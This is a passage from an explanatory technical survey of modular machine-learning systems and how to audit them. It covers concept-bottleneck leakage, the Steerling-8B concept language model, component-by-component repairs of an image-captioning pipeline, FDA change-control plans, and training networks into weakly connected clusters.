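| Independent | true concept labels | true concept labels |
| Sequential | true concept labels, after which engineers freeze it | the first module's scores |
| Joint | concept labels and final answers | the first module's scores, while they are still changing |

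Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. The first module can reduce that total by encoding extra information about the answer in its scores, especially if $\lambda$ is small. Sequential training seems to rule this out because engineers finish the first module before they train the second, so the answers can't influence the first. It is therefore a direct test of declaring a module complete.

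A concept bottleneck can let a model handle more cases without human help. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to judge whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts (one for each row, column and block). The models had to reach 99% accuracy on the boards they judged and leave the rest to a person. A concept bottleneck model judged 79.8% of the boards, while an undivided network judged only 2.6%.

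But small errors add up when an answer depends on so many concepts. If the 27 detectors are each 99% accurate and their errors are independent, at least one is wrong on 24% of boards. At 97% accuracy, at least one is wrong on 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the resolution of the pictures, the share of boards with at least one error rose similarly, from a quarter to more than half.

### A frozen module that gives away odd and even

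Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training on pictures of handwritten digits. The first module predicted two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the second classified the digit as odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true label for both concepts was therefore always "no", so a second module given the true labels could do no better than chance, an expected accuracy of 50%.

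The second module was trained on the probabilities output by the first, which had already been trained and frozen. It correctly classified 69% of the test pictures as odd or even.

By the usual standard, the first module would be right every time if it always answered no. But its output was a probability, which can differ between two pictures that both get a no. The probability depends on how far a picture lies from the module's boundary between yes and no, so it contains some information about what the picture looks like. The "is a 4" scores correlated with a picture's position along the main direction in which the pictures varied (−0.72), and so did the "is a 5" scores (−0.67). That position is enough to judge odd or even with 86% accuracy.

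Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless concepts to check whether the concepts 4 and 5 had leaked information because they are digits and resemble other digits. Each new concept was defined by a random flat boundary through the space of possible pictures, with everything on one side labelled yes. The pictures showed only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from probabilities |
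|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 random concepts, most of the information the task needed passed through the interface, although the concept names were meaningless. Even the yes-or-no labels reached 78.3%, because the answers to enough arbitrary questions about a picture narrow down what it shows.

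Leakage can also make a joined system score higher than its parts. In another of their experiments, each point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts. The first module identified the concept correctly 87.0% of the time, and the true concepts predicted the answer 74.5% of the time. The joined system scored 95.9%. When the researchers squeezed the first module's outputs into the range from 0 to 1, the joined system's score fell to 89.5%. How much a module leaks therefore depends partly on technical choices that an engineer might not think to record. If the second module does better with the first module's imperfect scores than with the true concepts, that is a warning sign of leakage.

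### Measuring what leaks

For an answer $y$, a true yes-or-no concept $c$ and the module's score $\hat{c}$, leakage can be defined as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty for someone who knows the true concept, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who also sees the score. The difference is the information the score adds about the answer beyond the true concept.

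Suppose four equally likely inputs all lack the concept.

| Input | True concept $c$ | Score $\hat{c}$ | Answer $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | even |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | even |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | odd |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | odd |

The true concept is 0 every time, so knowing it leaves odd and even equally likely, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing the score leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. Leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. If an engineer counts any score below 0.5 as no, the module still gets 100% on its concept test.

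Work from 2025 distinguishes two kinds of leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines them formally. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the answer than the concept's true label does ($I(\hat{c}; y) > I(c; y)$). In inter-concept leakage, one concept's score contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true label does. For example, a score for "has wings" might reveal the colour of the wings.

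Task leakage in this sense matches the conditional formula only if the score preserves everything the true concept reveals about the answer. In general,

$$I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y) = I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) - I(y; c \mid \hat{c})$$

The last term is the information about the answer that the true concept carries but the score has lost. An inaccurate module can lose as much information as it leaks, which makes the left side zero and hides the leak. The conditional formula would still detect it.

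When a module outputs many continuous numbers, researchers can only estimate these quantities, so they often use simpler tests. One is to predict each concept from the scores for the others. Mahinpei and colleagues did this with three concepts that were independent by construction, where the answer was yes if at least two of the three were present. Their measure gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. After joint training on all three concepts, each concept's score predicted the other concepts at about 0.65. When the researchers left the third concept off the list, each of the other two scores predicted it at about 0.75. On the same measure, the two-concept model's answers scored 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the true labels of the two concepts.

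Skirzyński and colleagues used a test that needs no true labels. They replaced each of a model's scores with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that a score of 0.4 became 0. This keeps the model's answer for each concept but removes any extra information in the exact score. If accuracy falls, the second module was relying on leakage.

They used it to explain a strange result from models that sorted pictures of robots into two types. When a model had learned the relevant concepts from accurate labels, correcting all its concept scores raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When another AI model had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting all the scores lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Replacing the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the loss came mainly from removing the extra information in the scores. The researchers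 saw the same drop on two real datasets.

Testing only whether a model's answers change can miss information that a module carries but the model barely uses. In one experiment, the concept list left out some shapes of robot feet. One design represented each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, and a separate network could tell from these numbers, with 99% accuracy, whether the unlisted feet were flat or pointed. The model itself made little use of this information, so an auditor who relied on that test could wrongly conclude that it wasn't there. A later module might start using it.

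### The price of closing the leak

Passing only yes-or-no answers across the interface removes the extra detail in the probabilities. With 100 random concepts, this lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a long enough list of yes-or-no answers can together reveal a lot.

Independent training doesn't remove the leak from the first module's scores, but the second module doesn't learn to use it because it trains only on true labels. If someone later retrains the second module on those scores, it can learn to use the leak without any change appearing in the first module's record.

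Another remedy is to train the concept signals to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they could still predict each of three concepts from the signals meant for the others. Two signals can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if one takes the values −1, 0 and 1 while the other takes 1, 0 and 1, their correlation is zero, even though the first determines the second.

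Designers can also add an unlabelled channel, hoping it will collect the missing information and stop the named scores from leaking. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the model with a missing third concept, the channel did not reliably pick up that concept, and the named scores still leaked.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model for classifying animals can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits scales. The model will be inaccurate unless the missing information gets through some other way.

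In a test on bird species with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.31%. Blocking leakage therefore lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points. The two models recognised the named concepts about equally well.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra signal contains what the concepts leave out about the answer, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, training replaces the concept scores with true labels and penalises any wrong answers that result. With this penalty, the leaky bird model improved when people corrected its concepts, whereas similar models without the penalty often did not.

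The leaky model trained with the penalty also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in this model and in the independently trained one. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 between two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the penalty, only 2.01 matched.

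This is a good argument for using such models, but it doesn't help much with auditing what they know. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 500 unlabelled numbers must matter a great deal. After people corrected several of its concepts, the leaky model was more accurate than the independently trained model with all 22 corrected. That advantage came from something outside the list of labelled concepts. It could be the shape of a beak, which would be harmless, or the background of the photograph, which would stop being a reliable cue when the bird was somewhere else. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks.

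### A language model with named concepts built in

In August 2026 the AI company Guide Labs described a much larger system of this type, a language model with eight billion parameters called Steerling-8B. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they trained it to express its internal signals partly as named concepts. All the results below are the company's own.

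No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so Guide Labs used language models to make one. They tagged 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and then trained a smaller model to label the full training text. To check the names, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted a list of characteristic words, but for only 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

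Steerling-8B generates text by filling in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). For each blank, the main network produces a long list of numbers, $h$. A concept module splits this signal into three pathways before the final layer turns it into a choice of token:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known pathway, $\hat{k}$, combines the active named concepts. The unknown pathway, $\hat{u}$, combines the active concepts from a set about three times as large, whose concepts emerged in training without names. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what remains after subtracting the other two. Late in training, each token used at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

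The final layer is linear, so each pathway contributes separately to a token's score, and the three contributions add up to it exactly. This lets an engineer list the concepts that raised or lowered the score. But the sum is exact because of how Guide Labs defined the residual, and it would be just as exact if the concepts' names were wrong. In normal use the residual restores everything the concepts leave out, so the final layer receives all of $h$ and the known pathway, though labelled, is not a bottleneck.

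Guide Labs trained the main network and the concept module jointly, so it never finished or tested the concept module on its own. Madsen and colleagues recognise the danger of leakage, such as a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To limit it, they at first replaced all predicted concepts with the labelled ones, much as in independent training, then gradually replaced fewer until the model used only its own predictions.

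They report four measurements, taken here before the final round of training to follow instructions.

| Measurement | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | whether the module detects the labelled concepts | 0.002 (lower is better) |
| Independence loss | whether the known and unknown pathways overlap | 1.546 (lower is better) |
| Concept contribution | the share of a token's score outside the residual | 0.876 (maximum 1) |
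| Known concept alignment | whether the tokens a concept favours fit its name | 3.77 out of 5 |

The tiny concept loss is weak evidence that the module recognises the concepts that are present, because the loss is averaged over all the named concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any one passage. If a typical passage had 10 of 33,000 concepts, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,000, would have a loss of about 0.003.

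The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, and later training reduced it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the model's growing reliance on its own predicted concepts. The loss measures only linear dependence, so it has the same weakness as the attempt to remove correlations between concept signals. It also compares the known pathway with the unknown one, so it does not test whether "sports" carries information about gender. The other three losses do not test this either.

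A language model produced the alignment score by comparing each concept's name with the tokens that concept most strongly favours. The researchers also tested concepts by amplifying them while the model wrote. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers amplified them. Further training on responding to amplified concepts raised the average presence of the target concept in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. This is useful evidence that the concepts influence the output, but a concept that pushes the text towards sports can also carry other information.

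None of these figures gives the share of the output that named concepts explain. If $K$, $U$ and $R$ are the known, unknown and residual contributions to a token's score, then

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|K| + |U|}{|K| + |U| + |R|}$$

The unnamed concepts count just as much as the named ones. The formula also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. Three invented cases give the same result:

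| $K$ | $U$ | $R$ | Total score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

Named concepts supply most of the score in the first case and little of it in the second. In the third, the known and unknown contributions cancel out, so the net score equals the residual. Steerling-8B's 0.876 is therefore only an upper limit on the average share from named concepts. Guide Labs could calculate that share by leaving $|U|$ out of the top of the fraction.

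Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train, so the comparison can't show how much the concept module reduces ability. There is clearer evidence that removing the residual reduces ability. When Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, its ability fell so much that they kept the residual. Without the residual, concept contribution would have been 1.0 by definition, even though the model would have had no more named concepts.

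## An image-captioning pipeline repaired one component at a time

A doctor who corrects a concept score in a concept bottleneck model can see whether the diagnosis improves. The same kind of test works on any system whose parts exchange something people can read. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied it to software that writes captions for photographs. They paid people to correct the output of one component, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and checked whether the final caption was better. This lets engineers estimate how much a better component would improve the captions before anyone builds one.

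### Three components and five repairs

The system has three components, each trained separately on photographs with human-written captions.

1. The visual detector lists the objects and activities in a photograph and gives each word a confidence score. It knows only 1,000 words.
2. The language model turns those words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photograph.
3. The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

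Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, simulated better versions of all three components. For the detector, they added or removed objects in one task and activities in another. For the language model, one task was to mark captions that made no sense, and another was to mark captions that were not fluent. Workers did both without seeing the photograph, because the language model doesn't receive it as input. For the reranker, they looked at the photograph and its top ten captions and chose up to three that fitted best. The most popular choice became the final caption.

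When a test combined repairs, the workers made them in order, so the captions they checked came from the corrected word list.

Workers also rated the final captions for 1,000 photographs on accuracy, detail, language and common sense. They then gave each caption an overall score from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as satisfactory. Nushi and colleagues gave no instructions for the overall score so that the workers would decide for themselves which qualities mattered most.

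### What each repair was worth

| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, all repairs | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The paper reports gains of 18%, 3% and 27% for the three components and a combined gain of 50%, all relative to the original 57.8%.

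Repairing the reranker helped most, although the system's designers had expected a better detector to help more. The test partly favors this repair, because workers make it by choosing the caption they like best, and the score measures whether workers like the caption. Still, the original reranker had plenty of room for improvement, since for 46.1% of the photographs, no worker chose the caption it had picked.

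Even a perfect reranker can only choose from the captions it is given. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the top ten, so reranking alone could succeed on at most about 80.8%. With all three components repaired, the pipeline reached 86.9%, so the earlier repairs must have supplied better candidates.

Repairing the language model removed 27.1% of the top ten captions but helped little, because most of the badly written captions had other faults too. An engineer who tested only the language model would have found many mistakes and might have overestimated the value of fixing them.

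All these figures assume nearly perfect repairs. A real upgrade would fix only some of a component's mistakes, and Nushi and colleagues suggest simulating that by applying only some of the workers' corrections.

### When a better component makes a worse caption

Correcting the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 percentage points, or seven captions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. But an automatic score that compares captions with human-written ones also fell, from 0.974 to 0.948, and correcting objects and activities together did slightly worse than correcting objects alone.

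In one photograph, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly included "computer" in its list of objects. The caption got worse after workers corrected the list, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correct activities also led to bad captions, such as "A woman holding an office".

After all the detector repairs, the average language score fell from 4.509 to 4.432 out of 5. An engineer who saw only that score might conclude that someone had damaged the language model, although nobody had changed it.

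Sometimes a correct word does not help. The detector found the horse in one unusual photograph, but the language model produced no caption that described the scene. Another photograph showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not among the system's 1,000 words.

### Why blame may not belong to one component

One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. The error can't be attributed to a single component, because all three contributed to it and a better output from any one of them might have prevented it.

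Other errors may need two repairs at once. If the detector misses an unusual object and the language model can't write a sensible sentence about it, fixing either one alone leaves the caption wrong. An engineer who tested each repair separately might conclude that neither component was at fault.

The sum of the separate gains counts a caption twice if either of two repairs would fix it and leaves out a caption that needs both, so the two kinds can cancel out. The separate gains for the three components add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the combined gain of 29.1, but this doesn't show that each component contributed independently. To identify both kinds of caption, engineers have to test combinations of repairs on the same photographs. Three components allow eight combinations, including the one with no repairs, and ten components allow 1,024.

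### How a component comes to depend on another's errors

A year earlier, Sculley, Holt and colleagues, a group of engineers at Google, had described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They call it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model starts to behave differently, retraining may change how much the model relies on all its other inputs. They extend the principle to training settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment.

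Taken literally, this claim is too strong for a chain of frozen parts. Nobody retrained the captioning system during the experiment, and repairing the reranker could not alter the detector's output. A change in such a chain affects only the parts that come after it. But a repair can still make those later parts perform worse, because training may have adapted them to mistakes made by earlier parts.

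Suppose a delivery company has a model that estimates van journeys, and its estimates are always five minutes too short. The company starts using bicycles, which take ten minutes longer than vans, and trains a small model to correct the van estimate instead of building a full model for bicycles. For a journey that really takes a van 30 minutes, the van model gives 25, and the bicycle model learns to add 15, which gives the right answer, 40. Engineers then fix the van model so that it gives 30. The bicycle model still adds 15, so its estimate becomes 45, and every bicycle estimate is now five minutes too long.

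Sculley and colleagues call a series of such models a correction cascade. It can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. They recommend training the original model to handle both cases, or building a separate one.

It also helps to know who uses a model's output, but this can be hard to find out. Another team may have found the van estimates in a log file and built something that depends on them without telling anyone. Two models can also affect each other without being connected. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, choosing better products changes what people click, which can change how the review model behaves.

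### Fixed versions, stated assumptions and retesting

As a precaution, engineers can keep using a frozen copy of an upstream model until they have checked its replacement. The delivery company could keep the old van model for bicycle estimates while it retrained the correction. Sculley and colleagues warn that old copies can become outdated and that maintaining several versions costs money.

Engineers can also write down what each part assumes about its inputs. Sculley and colleagues complain that learning systems often pass plain numbers to one another, and would like each prediction to come with details of the model that produced it and how other parts should use it. For the captioning system, engineers might record that the language model accepts words from a list of 1,000, with scores from a particular version of the detector. That would have warned them about the guitar but not the teddy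 bear, because nobody could list every scene to which the language model gives a low probability.

For this reason, engineers also need to retest the whole system after any change. Retesting can be much cheaper than diagnosing the system because it only requires rating the final captions. For 1,000 photographs, the full set of repairs and ratings cost at most $1,850, including $250 for those final ratings.

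Engineers need more than the average score to judge a repair. The detector repairs raised the average considerably but slightly lowered the scores of captions that had already been satisfactory. Engineers would see this if they compared each caption with the earlier one for the same photograph, or scored different kinds of photograph separately.

### Locked medical devices and planned changes

US medical-device regulators have had to decide how much a manufacturer may change a learning system after they authorise it. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, explains that a "locked" algorithm cannot change over time, which is close to what machine-learning researchers mean by "frozen". Locking makes a device easier to review, but it also preserves the device's faults, and manufacturers generally have to apply for authorisation again to make a significant improvement.

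In 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the results pass the agreed tests.

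The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts. They are the same three that the FDA's edition of December 2024 sets out in detail:

- a description of each planned change, including how often updates will happen
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria chosen in advance, and releasing the update
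- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what they do together

The 2024 edition describes a device as "primarily 'locked'" if its manufacturer updates it once a year or less, so locking is a matter of degree in this guidance. At the other extreme, the FDA will consider plans for devices that keep learning during use.

The 2024 edition recommends testing the entire device after each change and testing the combined effect of the changes. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from accumulating. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of emergencies, and an update may reduce that by at most 2 percentage points. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but the alarm would then detect only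 87.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because the total loss would be 3 points.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In one scenario the retraining succeeds, and the manufacturer releases the update without a new application. In another, neither the false alarms nor the detection rate changes, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't cover this, so the manufacturer must apply again before it can claim the new ability.

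This second scenario shows that an audit can miss something a system has learned. The model gained an ability while both of the plan's main measurements stayed the same, and the manufacturer found out only because someone noticed.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes in its summary of the current edition that most changes to the plan need a new application. The FDA therefore approves a limited set of changes to a whole device, without asking the manufacturer to explain what every module has learned.

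### An audit that covers one module and not another

Whole-system tests can show that a device works even when nobody can explain one of its parts. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a form for recording how well a system can explain its decisions, including whether it can answer "why?" and "what if?" questions and whether its explanations reflect the real reasons for its behaviour.

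The six systems used to try out the form include a taxi planner with three modules. The top module chooses goals using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The middle module is a standard planning program that works out how to achieve those goals. The bottom module carries out the individual actions using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network does the learning.

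A person can use the information the planning program records to construct highly reliable explanations, but only by hand. The bottom module provides no explanations. A single rating for the whole taxi planner would hide this difference, so Winikoff and colleagues recommend marking which answers apply to which module, or filling in a separate form for each module if the notes become too cluttered. So far only they have used the form, so it is not yet known whether other auditors would fill it in the same way.

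A high rating for the planner means that its explanations match its real reasons, not that its plans are good. The rating also gives limited help when a lower module fails. If a taxi turned into the wrong street, the planner's record could show that the plan named the right one, but not why the bottom module turned too early or whether the plan required a manoeuvre that module had never learned.

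## Training a network to divide into weakly connected clusters

Engineers built the captioning system from three components, but most neural networks have no such divisions. Daniel Filan hoped that training could create them. Since 2020, he and other researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and they can now produce networks whose parts barely connect, often with a modest loss in performance. But Béna and Goodman found that such parts do not necessarily do different jobs.

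### Measuring how separate the clusters are

Researchers look for clusters by treating the weights as connection strengths and grouping the neurons so that most of the strong connections fall inside groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared trained networks with copies with shuffled weights. The trained networks often divided more cleanly than all 320 shuffled copies, but they were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan and colleagues showed in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that developers could make simple networks easier to divide with little loss of accuracy.

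Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a measure that training can directly increase. Suppose $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next, and each neuron belongs to one cluster. Clusterability is the share of the total squared weight that lies within clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

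For example, take four neurons in each layer and two clusters:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eight weights within clusters contribute 4 each, or 32 in total, and the eight between clusters contribute 1 each. Clusterability is 32/40 = 0.8. If all the weights were equal, it would be 0.5, or $1/k$ with $k$ equal clusters. Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling, and makes one strong connection between clusters count for more than several weak ones.

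By this measure, ordinary networks are highly entangled. When Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm to divide a layer of an image classifier into two clusters, clusterability was only 0.6.

### Clusters that researchers choose in advance

To make a network more clusterable, Golechha and colleagues add the measure to the training objective. Training minimises

$$\text{task error} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

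where $C_u$ is the clusterability of layer $u$, and $\lambda$ sets how much separation matters compared with accuracy.

They chose the clusters arbitrarily, as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting with clusters that an algorithm had found gave no lasting benefit. The boundaries in the finished network are therefore wherever the researchers put them. A small language model called Pythia-70m accepted almost any number of clusters after two passes through the fine-tuning data:

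| Number of clusters | Clusterability with equal weights | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

The loss of ability depended on the task. One small transformer learned modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum reaches 113. It solved the task completely with no connections between clusters, apparently using the same method as an ordinary network. But when Golechha and colleagues tested Gemma, a larger language model, on chemistry questions, the clustered version did worse than the unclustered one. This is an exception to their conclusion that clustering did not reduce overall performance on the tasks they studied.

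Clustering did make the computations smaller. For each kind of picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers removed every connection that the network didn't need to recognise that class. What remained in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters, on average, than what remained in the clustered one. This can't simply be because clustering had already removed those connections. A layer with 64 neurons on each side and four equal clusters has 3,072 connections between clusters, about 1% of the classifier's 271,424 parameters. (The paper gives 1,024, which is the number within clusters.)

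Separate clusters could also make an audit shorter. If each of 64 neurons is either on or off, the layer has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion. If the layer is split into four clusters of 16, each cluster has 65,536 patterns, for a total of 262,144. Golechha and colleagues use similar counts to argue that clustering greatly simplifies a network. But the whole layer can still produce every combination of the clusters' patterns, so the smaller total is useful only if an auditor can safely examine each cluster alone.

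### Do the clusters have different jobs?

An earlier workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, reported that clusters learned disjoint circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. In the 2025 paper, the researchers tested this by switching off every cluster but one, to see whether the remaining cluster was sufficient to recognise a class, and by switching off only one cluster, to see whether it was necessary.

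In the clustered network, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships by itself. But the researchers found similar specialisation when they ran the same tests on clusters in an ordinary network, so they could not credit it to the training. With Gemma, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version had clusters that specialised in particular kinds of chemistry question.

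The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret because Golechha and colleagues describe the same chart in opposite ways. The chart shows how many of four clusters could each make a correct prediction with the other three switched off. In the main text, they write that only one or two clusters could do this for most examples in the clustered model, which would suggest a division of labour. In an appendix, they write that three often could, which would suggest duplication. In a related test on one layer, 80% of the examples needed more than one cluster for a correct prediction.

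### Making long connections expensive

In 2023, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed a different method, brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position in space and penalised connections according to their strength and length. Training also periodically swapped neurons within a layer if that shortened the important connections. Neurons that exchange information should therefore end up close together, and the network should separate into visible groups. Liu and colleagues used the method mainly to make diagrams of small networks easier to read.

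Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended it to reinforcement learning and then tested what the groups did. Their penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\left( (d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}| + 1 \right)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a weight and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the neurons it connects. Distances between neighbouring layers range from 1 to about 1.41. A weight of 2 costs about 0.10 at the shortest distance and 0.66 at the longest, nearly seven times as much. The logarithm also makes one strong connection cheaper than two weak ones with the same total strength, which encourages the network to use fewer connections.

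The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and played simple games on a grid. In one game, the player had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. In another, there were two keys and it had to go to the correct one. After the main training, the researchers deleted very weak connections and trained the networks again without the penalty. As the penalty increased, the networks divided by direction of movement, with one module for left and right and another for up and down. In the key game, both modules kept using information about which key was correct, since neither could navigate without it.

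To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. It merges groups of neurons to maximise the sum of two scores, isolation and alignment. Isolation is the share of a module's total connection strength that stays inside the module. Alignment measures how closely groups based on the weights match groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match, and an alignment of about 0 is no better than chance.

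| Penalty $\lambda$ | Isolation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.775 | 0.237 |
| 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.571 |
| 0.15 | 0.949 | 0.825 |

With the weakest penalty, the modules already looked fairly separate in the wiring but matched the neurons' activity poorly. Soligo and colleagues consider the alignment score less reliable in this range. Both scores are also somewhat inflated, because the algorithm chooses its groups to make them high.

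The more convincing evidence comes from changing the weights. The researchers disabled one module at a time by replacing all its parameters with −50, then ran 10,000 games. In the three-dimensional obstacle game, the results were:

| Module disabled | Share of moves in its directions, before | After | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77% |
| Forward and backward | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Left and right | 43% | 6% | 45% |
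| Up and down | 21% | 6% | 53% |

Each module controlled movement in its own directions. Reversing the sign of a module's weights reduced the share of games won to an average of 21%, a larger drop than disabling the module caused. A reversed module steered the player the wrong way, while a disabled one left the other modules to determine the move.

Soligo and colleagues also conclude, too generously, that the remaining modules kept their decision-making ability, because the proportion of moves that ended in failure did not increase. Their figures imply that an average game grew from about 3 moves to 25 when they disabled the forward-and-backward module, so each move was less likely to end the game in any way. The share of games lost rose from 23% to 60%. Some of those losses were unavoidable for a player that could barely move forwards, but the test can't show how many.

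The labels described the modules less accurately when the penalty was weaker. In one version of the key game, disabling the left-and-right module reduced left and right moves only from 50% to 28%, but the share of games won fell from 99% to 16%. The label "left and right" would therefore give an engineer an incomplete description of what that module does.

By the time the modules first became visible, the penalty had reduced average success by about 12% in the obstacle games and 0.8% in the key game. It also increased training time by 17%, but the resulting networks had at least 89% fewer parameters. It is unknown whether similar modules would appear in a large network, because the method has been tested only in these small experiments and one on Pong.

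### Making modules compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) leave the weights unconstrained and control which module handles each input. Their August paper, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argues that forcing weights into clusters reduces accuracy and fails to give the clusters meaningful roles.

They divide a layer into modules, run an input through it and measure how strongly each module responds. The strongest response wins, and the network sets the outputs of the other modules to zero. Only the winner then learns from the error on that input. A formula converts the strengths into probabilities $q$, one for each module, and training adds two objectives:

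$$L_{\text{route}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i))}_{\text{decide clearly}} \; - \; \underbrace{H(\bar{q})}_{\text{use every module}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of inputs in a batch, $\bar{q}$ is the average of their probabilities, and $H$ is entropy, which is low when one module has nearly all the probability and high when they share it evenly. The first objective favours a clear winner for each input. The second stops one module from winning everything. With two modules and two inputs, the possible outcomes include:

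| Probabilities for input 1 | Probabilities for input 2 | First term | Second term | $L_{\text{route}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
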